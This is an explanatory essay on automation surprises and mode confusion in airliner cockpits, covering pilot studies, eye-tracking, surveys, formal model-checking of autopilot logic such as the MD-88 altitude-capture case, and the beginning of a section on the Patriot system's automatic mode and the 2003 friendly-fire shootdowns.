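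Some pilots still had gaps in their knowledge of even everyday procedures. The approach mode will not start a descent unless the pilot has first selected a lower altitude. Five of the 14 experienced pilots forgot this step and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

### Why the gaps persist

Sarter and Woods attributed these results partly to weak feedback. Pilots have to gather information about the automation from several displays and work out what it means. The glideslope failure is an extreme case because its main sign was that something was missing.

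The pilots' mental models also had gaps. In vertical navigation, a descent can either follow a calculated path or give priority to speed. Only nine of the 20 pilots knew how the system controlled speed in the first kind of descent, and only eight knew for the second. A pilot who doesn't know this can't easily tell whether the aircraft is behaving normally.

Some pilots had the right knowledge but did not use it. The three who realised they had forgotten the autothrottle could explain how it behaved during take-off, but this had not helped them when the researchers asked how they would stop. Educational psychologists call this inert knowledge. Such knowledge helps explain why a written examination is a poor test of whether a pilot can manage the automation.

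The last cause is that normal flying seldom exposes the gaps in pilots' knowledge. Few flights include an aborted take-off, and pilots can avoid modes they find confusing by relying on a few familiar ones. When a situation becomes too complicated, they can stop programming the computer and give the autopilot simple commands through its control panel. This is sensible, but it keeps them from discovering what they don't know. One participant told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that surveys understate the problem because pilots can't report gaps they haven't discovered.

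These causes reinforce each other. If the display doesn't make clear what the automation is doing, nothing corrects a pilot who guesses wrong, and the wrong belief makes the display harder to interpret next time. Randall Mumaw, then a human-factors researcher at Boeing, reached a similar conclusion in *What's it doing now?* (2000). He wrote that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but not why it worked as it did or when to use each mode, and expected them to learn the rest on the job. That was difficult because pilots got little feedback in flight and had nobody to teach them.

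Sarter and Woods had good evidence that the gaps existed but less evidence about what caused them. They did not compare different displays or training courses, so their study can't show how much each contributed. They also tested a small group of volunteers on one aircraft type and chose situations where they expected trouble, so the share of wrong answers doesn't show how much of a normal flight pilots spend confused.

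A larger study, published in 2017, supports the idea that experience alone does not close the gaps. In it, 202 airline pilots were asked to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events, and it fell as the automation involved became more complex. Pilots with more flying hours or more experience of automation did no better, and where they had trained on automation made no difference.

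Sarter and Woods also studied the Airbus A320, whose automation could do more on its own, to find out whether their findings were peculiar to one generation of Boeing aircraft. In their 1993 report, they had described the A320's "open descent" mode, which puts the engines at idle and ignores programmed altitude limits. Pilots could activate it in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, which Sarter and Woods linked to a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

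Researchers asked A320 pilots about automation surprises they had experienced and how they monitored the aircraft, and later ran a full simulator study. Mode errors and surprises also occurred on the A320. Notably, crews often intervened late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. When automation can carry out a long series of actions on its own, a confused operator can get into trouble by doing nothing.

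### What pilots look at

Even a pilot who understands every mode has to read the mode labels to know which mode is active. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a label when it changes. In a 2004 report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), Boeing researchers wrote that 30–40% of these changes still go undetected.

Pilots can miss a mode change because they don't look at the label, or because they look but don't understand it. To separate these possibilities, Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens recorded pilots' eye movements during a simulated flight and afterwards tested what each pilot knew about the modes. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines each spent about an hour flying the simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The flight included late changes of runway, altitude and speed, and a failure of the glideslope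 signal. The researchers also displayed false mode labels, twice for the vertical mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilots would notice.

A study published in 2007 found that pilots watched basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Very few of the pilots who looked at a wrong label or setting corrected it, according to Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*.

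During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a vertical navigation mode called "VNAV ALT", which holds the current altitude. The pilots needed "VNAV PTH", which follows the programmed path and would begin the descent at the right point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode before that point. Nine looked at the "VNAV ALT" indication but took no action, and the other seven apparently did not look at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand the cause.

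So in most of the 16 failures, the pilot had looked at the label. Making pilots look at the labels more often would therefore not be enough, though 16 failures are too few to prove that misunderstanding is generally the larger problem. The nine who looked may not have taken in the letters, as was probably the case with the officers of the Royal Majesty, or they may have read them correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Eye movements alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

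Mumaw and Billman give several reasons to be cautious about eye-tracking data. A pilot may stare at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated radio message. People can also miss something in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half the people following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Eye trackers can also miss what a pilot notices in peripheral vision, such as a fast-moving altitude scale.

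Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. Researchers can ask pilots to talk through what they notice, briefly hide the display and ask for the current values, test what pilots know about each mode, and record whether they take the right action. Taking the right action is the strongest single sign that a pilot has noticed and understood a problem, because pilots usually have to do both before correcting it. It doesn't prove understanding, though, as one of the four pilots who disconnected the autothrottle showed.

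An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews to test whether pilots divide their attention in a way that makes this likely. When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying spent much less time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or banking, and more time on the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction. If both pilots neglect the same instrument, the second is less likely to notice a problem the first has missed.

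*New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) describes recent research in which eye movements alone were enough to distinguish the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring. This doesn't contradict Jarvis, because two people can have distinct habits and still neglect the same instrument. It also doesn't show whether either pilot notices mode changes.

Researchers also still know little about what effective monitoring looks like, for either pilot or for the crew as a whole. Sarter (2024) reached this conclusion in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, after reviewing the research for the FAA and holding three focus groups with a total of twelve aviation professionals. Existing guidance tends to describe the desired result without explaining how pilots should achieve it. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring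 Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found that pilots who successfully completed a set of challenges moved their attention to whichever display mattered most for the task. They question whether instructors could identify a fixed pattern of eye movements and teach it.

### How often surprises happen

Simulator studies can't establish how common surprises are, because the researchers create the conditions for them. Surveys of working pilots are better suited to this. In the most detailed one, 200 Dutch airline pilots answered a questionnaire about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts) first reported the results, and *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the same answers to compare two theories of why surprises happen.

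Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots about mode confusion. *Automation Surprise*, a news article from Avi-Go, gives his main result along with figures from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 FAA report. Because these figures are secondhand, they deserve less weight than the Dutch ones.

| Evidence | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Boer and Dekker | Surprises that Dutch pilots noticed and remembered | About three per pilot per year |
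| Field, in Avi-Go's account | Mode confusion events that pilots reported | About two per pilot per year |
| FAA report, in Avi-Go's account | Reviewed accidents in which an automation surprise played a part | 23% |
| FAA report, in Avi-Go's account | Reviewed safety incidents in which an automation surprise played a part | 45% |

The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one for every 110 flights. In about 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimated that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

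The Dutch survey counted some events that involved no mode confusion. One pilot described an aircraft turning back towards an earlier point on the route after he had programmed a new approach. He knew why it did this, but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. The survey also missed any confusion that the pilots never discovered. The 747 pilots' behaviour in the simulator suggests that crews miss many mode changes that make no difference to the flight, and nobody counts these.

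Field's different figure is unsurprising, because he asked about mode confusion, while the Dutch researchers asked about anything that made a pilot wonder what the automation was doing. Two a year and three a year measure different things, but they are close enough to suggest that most pilots notice such events from time to time. According to Avi-Go, vertical navigation caused the most trouble in Field's survey, as it had for Sarter and Woods's 737 pilots.

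The FAA percentages are shares of events that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how many flights include a surprise. An event can also have several causes. According to Avi-Go, errors in manual flying played a part in 60% of the accidents, and incorrect mode selection in 27%. The 23% therefore does not measure the share of accidents that better automation would have prevented.

### Do these concepts explain anything?

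Some human-factors researchers object to how their colleagues use ideas such as complacency and loss of situation awareness. (Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next, and mode awareness is the part of it that concerns automation.) Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel explain the objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), using complacency as their main example.

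Dekker and Hollnagel argued that terms such as "mode awareness" replace one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts. Suppose an investigator writes that a crew missed a mode change because they had lost mode awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the change, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove such explanations wrong, since any error can count as evidence of lost awareness, and that people stretch the terms to cover situations they were never meant for.

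Sarter's 2024 report cites an International Civil Aviation Organization review of 24 accidents in which crews flew into the ground without realising it. The reviewers concluded that in half of them the crew "did not monitor properly". That is probably true, but it adds little to the fact that the crews did not know they were about to hit the ground, and designers and instructors can't use it to decide what to change.

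Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They pointed to many experiments that had measured all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports. They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance. Awareness, for example, is distinct if a person can be well aware of a situation and still perform badly, or perform well without being aware of it.

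The take-off test supports them on this point. One pilot gave the right answer without understanding the reason, and three understood the autothrottle but gave the wrong answer. Neither result would be possible if "lack of knowledge" were only a label for the error.

But the same study shows why Dekker and Hollnagel were concerned. Sarter and Woods wrote that the underlying reason for the problems they observed seemed to be a lack of mode awareness, but their evidence for this was largely the problems themselves, such as the failure to predict mode labels. Their more specific explanations are more useful because researchers can test them. If weak feedback is the cause, for example, a better display should reduce the errors.

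Dekker and colleagues later tried to test the two ways of thinking against each other, using the Dutch survey. One was a model by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in which operators come to trust automation too much, stop paying enough attention to it, and lose awareness of the situation. The other was a model by Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field, in which people interpret what they see through their current understanding and are surprised when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore.

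De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each model and concluded that the survey favoured the second on all of them:

- If surprises come from excessive trust, a surprise should reduce that trust considerably. Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 59% reported no change in their trust.
- If pilots have stopped paying attention, an alarm or a colleague should usually alert them. In fact, 89% said they had noticed the problem themselves.
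- If the first model is right, pilots should blame excessive trust or poor awareness. They more often blamed a system malfunction, a wrong input or a lack of knowledge.

This is weaker support than it appears. Pilots who discover they pressed the wrong button have no reason to trust the automation less. The survey asked about events that had made pilots exclaim in surprise, which favours events they noticed themselves. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may also prefer to remember solving the problem on their own.

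The figures for causes are the least convincing, because the paper mixes two ways of calculating percentages. Pilots could name several causes for each event, and they gave 315 answers for the 180 events. The 63% for system malfunction is a share of events, but the 12% for excessive trust (38 mentions) is a share of answers, and would be 21% as a share of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as seems likely, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

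The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how one interprets the answers of the 63% who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker argue that because airliners are so reliable, most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working correctly. This is plausible and fits the simulator results, but the survey did not check what the equipment had done in each case. De Boer and Dekker inferred a faulty mental model from a pilot's surprise, which is close to the reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel had criticised.

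The two sides disagree more about where to look for a remedy than about the facts. Dekker and Woods, in a 2024 paper that Barshi cites, describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong", which directs attention to the machine's design. Parasuraman and Manzey wanted to make operators less prone to complacency. The 747 experiment suggests that researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring separately whether a pilot looked at the label, knew what the mode does, and acted. The term "loss of mode awareness" covers both the nine pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing and the seven who apparently never looked. A more conspicuous label might help the seven but would probably do little for any of the nine who read it and did not know what it meant.

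## Finding and removing mode confusion during design

Simulator studies of pilots usually find confusing modes after the aircraft has entered service. During design, test pilots can fly simulated missions with a proposed autopilot, but they have time to test only a small fraction of the situations that could arise. In the late 1990s, computer scientists and human-factors researchers began to search for the remaining problems by calculation. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) explains one such method and applies it to an autopilot that climbed through its target altitude.

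The method describes a system as a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for how events move the system from one state to another. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again. Autopilots suit this kind of description because they consist mostly of logic. According to Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems.

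The analysis has five steps:

1. Write the machine as a state machine, keeping only the details that affect its mode changes.
2. Write the operator's mental model as another state machine, usually a smaller one.
3. Specify which beliefs of the operator match which states of the machine.
4. Run both on the same events, in every possible order, and look for a point where they no longer match.
5. Change the design, the display or the training, and search again.

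Model checking automates the fourth step. A program begins in the starting state, applies every possible event, records any new states, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state where the two machines don't match, it prints a counterexample, the sequence of events that led there.

The mental model can omit details without being wrong. A pilot doesn't need to know how an autopilot calculates a smooth level-off, only that the aircraft will level off. The search therefore ignores differences in detail and looks for cases where the two machines predict different behavior.

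Rushby acknowledges that a test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than a few lines of code do, but argues that a computer can examine all of the code's possible interactions with the autopilot. He writes that in hardware and communications design, a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than partial testing of the real system. He recommends using model checking alongside experiments with people. Model checking can also start earlier, before a simulator is available.

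### The MD-88 that missed its altitude

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study by Everett Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. After one crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet, air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. As they passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds airspeed.

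Three seconds later, the autopilot entered its altitude capture mode to begin levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, but now it had no altitude to stop at. As the aircraft passed its target, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

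In fact, altitude capture had armed. The autopilot disarmed it on entering the mode that levels the aircraft off, and the only sign was that "ALT" disappeared from a window on the mode display. Nobody can react to a display in a tenth of a second, so a clearer label would not have stopped the captain from turning the wheel, but it might have helped him notice the problem during the rest of the climb, which lasted perhaps another 15 seconds.

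Rushby reduces the autopilot to two variables. The pitch mode can be vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold, and capture is either armed or not. The mental model has just one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot's model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Changes the pitch mode | No effect on capture |
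| The pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it was armed | The same |
| The aircraft gets near the selected altitude | If capture is armed, enters altitude capture mode and disarms capture | No effect on capture |
| The aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If it was capturing, enters altitude hold | The capture is complete |

The two machines match if the pilot expects a capture exactly when capture is armed or the pitch mode is altitude capture. Rushby gave this condition to a program called Murφ, which found a counterexample in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time:

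| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft gets near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) uses diagrams to show why the effect of turning the wheel looks arbitrary to the pilot. The autopilot will stop at the selected altitude both when capture is armed and when it is already levelling off, and the pilot's model treats these two states as one. Turning the wheel cancels the capture in only one of them, so a pilot who doesn't distinguish them can't predict the result.

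Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, had already analysed this example by hand with Palmer. They proposed that capture should stay armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and enters altitude hold. Turning the wheel during the level-off would then change how the aircraft climbed without removing the altitude limit, so the original surprise would not occur.

When Rushby checked the changed design, Murφ found another surprise. Because altitude hold now disarmed capture, if a pilot paused a climb by pressing altitude hold and then resumed climbing, the climb would have no limit, but the pilot would still expect one. Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspended capture without disarming it. The next search found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during the level-off, capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore the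 button during that phase. The final search covered all seven states the combined model could reach and found no mismatch.

Leveson and Palmer had not reported the problem with altitude hold, even though the example is tiny. This is good evidence that automated searches find things that careful readers miss. But they had warned that their change might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. A pilot who selected vertical speed mode near the target altitude might see the autopilot return to altitude capture immediately. Rushby's model can't show whether this would be a problem, because it contains no altitudes or times. He also says he has no idea whether the model accurately represents the real MD-88 autopilot.

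Because the model leaves out detail, it allows impossible sequences as well as possible ones. For example, an aircraft can reach its target altitude before it gets near it. If the search finds no mismatch in any of the model's sequences, there is none in those that could really happen. However, some counterexamples are false alarms, and an engineer then has to add detail to rule them out.

### Does the display show enough?

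So far, the pilot in Rushby's model has always remembered whether capture is armed. Rushby next modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and this produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. In the repaired design, the pilot's belief was now correct after each of their own actions, however often they had forgotten. The light therefore provides enough information to correct the pilot's belief, but a real pilot still has to look at it.

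Degani and Heymann test more directly whether a display gives a user who knows the machine's rules enough information to predict its next state. The prediction only has to cover differences that matter for the task, so the user's model and the display can both be much simpler than the machine. The cruise control that Degani misjudged fails the test because its switches were in the same positions whether or not it was about to take over.

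They apply the test to the autopilot of a modern airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet, and the autopilot enters capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend. If the crew selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there, but if they select 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which capture began.

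In an incident reported to NASA, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet had reached about 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 feet, but the autopilot was already in capture mode and kept the aircraft climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was then 28,500 feet.

Degani and Heymann write that this rule was in neither the manual nor the training, and that pilots were practically unaware of it. Teaching it would not have solved the problem, because the display doesn't show or store the altitude at which capture began. Pilots could know that altitude only if they happened to read it at the moment the mode changed. Either the display has to show whether the aircraft will capture the new altitude, or the autopilot has to behave differently. Unlike Rushby, Degani and Heymann validated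 their model using simulator time that an aerospace company provided.

Pilots who ran into this behaviour tended to blame themselves for inattention or report a malfunction, and mechanics then found nothing wrong with the autopilot.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives a more general definition of when an operator knows enough. Nobody can know everything a complex system might do, so the paper sets two minimum requirements. The operator's knowledge must be sound, meaning that their beliefs are true, and adequate, meaning that they can always tell when the system is doing something it shouldn't. In the MD-88, the captain's knowledge became unsound when he turned the wheel, and he discovered this only as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

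Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, apply a similar analysis to the switch that let pilots stop unwanted trim by moving the control column against it. Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots had no indication of whether MCAS or another system was moving the stabiliser, so they couldn't predict whether pulling back would stop it, even though the behaviour was completely predictable to a designer.

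Barshi and colleagues' diagram makes the conflict obvious, but they drew it after the accidents, when they knew which switch mattered. Designers would have had to find the conflict among all the other interactions in the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues argue that designers could do this by routinely modelling systems during design, and suggest that a prominent mode indication, an alert or training could then have made the difference visible to crews.

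### Leveson's list of risky features

Designers can also check a design for features that have often caused confusion, without writing a mental model. Leveson and her colleagues drew on Sarter and Woods's pilot studies to compile a list of these features in six categories. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes the categories and applies them. Most of the accidents and incidents covered earlier involved a feature from at least one category.

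| Design feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same entry or display has different meanings in different modes | The A320 window that showed an angle or a vertical speed |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar actions or situations get different responses | Pulling back stopped other nose-down trim on the 737 MAX, but not MCAS |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without an explicit command | The MD-88 entering altitude capture |
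| Limits on the operator's authority | The automation refuses or restricts a command | The autopilot that would not turn below a certain height |
| Unintended side effect | An action also changes something else | Pulling the thrust levers to idle put Asiana 214's autothrottle in HOLD |
| Lack of feedback | The display doesn't show what the operator needs | MCAS had no mode label |

Rodriguez and colleagues searched for these features in the descent logic of a flight management system. They based the logic on an MD-11 pilot's guide but invented many details, so their results don't describe the real aircraft. In one case, the automation stopped a descent because the aircraft was too fast, and resumed it once the speed had fallen. A message about the speed appeared, but the mode label never changed. They suggested announcing when the descent stopped and restarted, which would keep the indirect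 mode change but make it easier to notice.

They also found that two messages were inconsistent. "ADD DRAG" meant that the pilot had to extend the speed brakes, but "REDUCE DRAG" required no action, because the automation would add thrust if the speed fell further. A pilot who learned the meaning of one message could easily misinterpret the other.

People can check a design against the list by reading it, but this is unreliable for large designs because they contain too many combinations. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, analysed a representative specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates the steering commands for the autopilot. They used a model checker and a theorem prover, a program that helps engineers construct logical proofs.

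One of their searches concerned "roll", a default mode that engages when another mode ends and that pilots never select directly. Joshi and colleagues listed 19 ways for the system to enter it and tried to prove that there were no others. The proof failed and revealed two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all.

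Joshi and colleagues also used the tools to find hidden modes, which change how the system responds but don't appear on the pilot's display. Pressing the flight director switch could turn off the mode labels or leave them on, depending partly on whether the other pilot's flight director was on. A pilot could check that only by looking at the other pilot's display. The researchers thought this hidden mode was probably not a significant source of confusion.

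Another proof showed that no two combinations of the system's modes produced the same display. This is a useful minimum standard but a weak one, because the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty would have met it, and the ship's officers still missed the change of mode.

A design that passes Rushby's check can still have a feature on the list. Joshi and colleagues include ignored commands among the features that cause confusion, because an operator may think the system has accepted the command. Rushby's last repair makes the autopilot ignore a button. The pilot in his model knows this, but a real pilot who presses the button and sees no response might not know that the autopilot has ignored it.

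### Fewer modes, clearer indications and consent

The simplest remedy for a confusing mode is to remove it. Airlines can do this only indirectly. AeroSafety World notes that some have policies that prohibit certain modes or require others. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, reports that many airlines avoided training pilots on functions they considered too complex, either by putting up a placard barring the function or by teaching only a limited use of it.

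Such policies reduce the number of modes that pilots select, but they don't affect the mode changes that the automation makes by itself. An MD-88 would still have entered altitude capture under any of them. Manufacturers can remove a mode, but most modes, including Boeing's HOLD, serve a purpose.

A better target is the complexity of the mental model a pilot needs. The repaired MD-88 design still has four pitch modes, but the pilot can predict whether the aircraft will stop by keeping track of one fact. Rushby suggests using the model's complexity to judge a design. If even the simplest mental model that correctly tracks a machine needs many states, the machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

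Clearer indications, such as Airbus's four-digit display of vertical speed, are often cheaper than redesigning the automation. But the 747 experiment suggested that more conspicuous labels would help only some pilots. A display that shows what the aircraft will do next should help more of them, including those who don't remember what the labels mean.

Sherry and colleagues studied an autopilot that showed the same pair of labels whether the aircraft was going to capture its assigned altitude or fly away from it. They built a web-based trainer that labels each control with what it would do at that moment and marks the region in which the autopilot would begin to level off. These aids fade as training progresses, since the real cockpit doesn't have them. When they described the trainer, they had planned an experiment comparing it with ordinary manuals but had not yet run it. The cognitive scientist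 Edwin Hutchins instead proposed an interface for the cockpit itself, on which crews could see the state of the automation, control it and discuss it.

The remaining option is to have the automation ask for consent before it changes mode. Wiener and Curry left open in 1980 whether it should. Asking would prevent some surprises, but it isn't suitable for every change. Speed protection can't wait for a busy pilot to answer, and an autopilot that asked before levelling off might fly through its target altitude while it waited. Joshi and colleagues point out that indirect mode changes follow naturally from delegating work to automation, and that eliminating them would also eliminate its benefits.

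Consent also depends on the operator understanding the request. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked Boeing 757 pilots to approve or reject changes that the automation proposed in response to air traffic control instructions. In 2001 they reported that the pilots often missed conflicts between the proposals and their own intentions, particularly under time pressure. Pilots also can't make an informed decision about allowing a mode if they don't know what it does. Consent is therefore most useful when there is time to consider the change and the request describes its effect on the flight, such as "stop descending", rather than naming a mode.

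### The certification rule

Section 25.1302 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations and its European counterpart, CS 25.1302, set requirements for the equipment that crews use on the flight decks of large aeroplanes. Its operationally relevant behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene in a way that suits the task. Regulators had already called autoflight mode confusion "a significant safety concern" in a 2002 advisory circular on flight guidance systems, quoted by Joshi and colleagues.

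The rule concerns trained crews, so a manufacturer can't meet it by showing that its own engineers can predict what the equipment will do. But it does not require model checking or any other specific method. The methods described here could be used to define "predictable" precisely, as meaning that a pilot who knows what the training teaches and can see the display should be able to tell what the next mode will be. The autopilot that Degani and Heymann examined would not meet that standard, although certification officials had approved it.

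### What the check leaves out

Engineers can model a machine because they designed it, but they have no specification of its operator. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider models of people much harder to develop than models of machines or their surroundings. Rushby and colleagues use a generic mental model rather than modelling individuals. They take it from training material or from a simple requirement, such as that a button should work like an on-off switch. This makes sense for finding design flaws, since a mismatch with the official training is a problem for any pilot. But a generic model doesn't establish what pilots actually believe, and many 737 pilots had beliefs that no manual would have taught them.

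Researchers can also interview users to find out how they think a system works. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke, 2002) describes a project on Rolland, an autonomous wheelchair that takes over some of the steering to avoid obstacles. The researchers derived a mental model by interviewing a user, and worked out the wheelchair's actual behaviour from its software. The specifications of the mental model and the behaviour took 1,200 lines in total. An interview captures real beliefs, but only those that the person interviewed holds and can put into words.

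A successful check also proves nothing about what the model omits. Rushby says his method does not address pilots who have trouble recalling the right mental model or who have too much to attend to. Moses and Shamo assume that the operator reads and understands the display. To find the mismatch between the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and its autopilot, an analyst would have had to model both devices and the loss of the satellite signal.

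Including more of the world in a model gives the model checker more states to search. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 reachable states, and model checkers routinely handle tens of millions, but numerical quantities such as altitude can make the number of states unmanageable or infinite. Model checking also requires explicit rules for how the machine behaves, which a component that learned its behaviour from data does not have.

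Later work combines the search with other methods. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs it with simulations of pilots and automation interacting over time, which can represent some of the timing and movement that a simple state machine leaves out. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader hazard analysis that also considers organisations and their safety culture. This analysis could cover causes such as an airline's failure to include a known exception in its manuals, as happened at Asiana.

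Counterexamples and the items on Leveson's list do not show how often a design will confuse people or how serious the results will be. Joshi and colleagues propose that pilots, engineers and human-factors experts review each finding, and Rodriguez and colleagues also leave the final judgement to human-factors experts. Rushby's example is stronger evidence than most because a real captain had already made the error that the program found. The two later surprises came only from the model, and Rushby did not test whether they would confuse a pilot.

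## Automatic engagement modes and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Both Patriot crews believed they were firing at an enemy missile. In the second case, an officer also gave an order that would only have prepared the launchers in one mode, but the system was in another mode, in which the order made them fire.

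### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, and MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describe how a target passes from the radar to the launchers:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computers open a track for it, which is a running record of its position, motion and assigned identity.
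2. The computers classify the track by its height, speed and path. They also check for a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.
3. An icon on the screen shows the operators the result, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
4. The operators consider what else they know about the object and apply their rules of engagement.
5. The operators or the computers decide whether to fire.
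6. A launcher fires, and the interceptor steers itself to the target. The operators can still abort it in flight.

The semi-automatic and automatic modes differ at the fifth step. A battery in semi-automatic mode needs the operator's authorisation to fire, while one in automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it, so it will launch if the operator is distracted or can't decide.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. It reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which the two modes would be roughly adjacent. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto it.

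John Hawley considered Patriot's automatic mode much more than one step beyond its semi-automatic mode. He is an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. He writes that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system before it. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle once the operators gave the go-ahead.

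That suited a nuclear war, in which there would be little time and commanders would tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where tracks are much easier to misidentify. Hawley mainly objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Operators can stop a launch, but they have few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the engagement while the computer is running it.

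When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews defending against Iraqi Scuds switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. The Army regarded the results as a triumph, and President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, which built Patriot, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that the true figure was no more than four out of 47.

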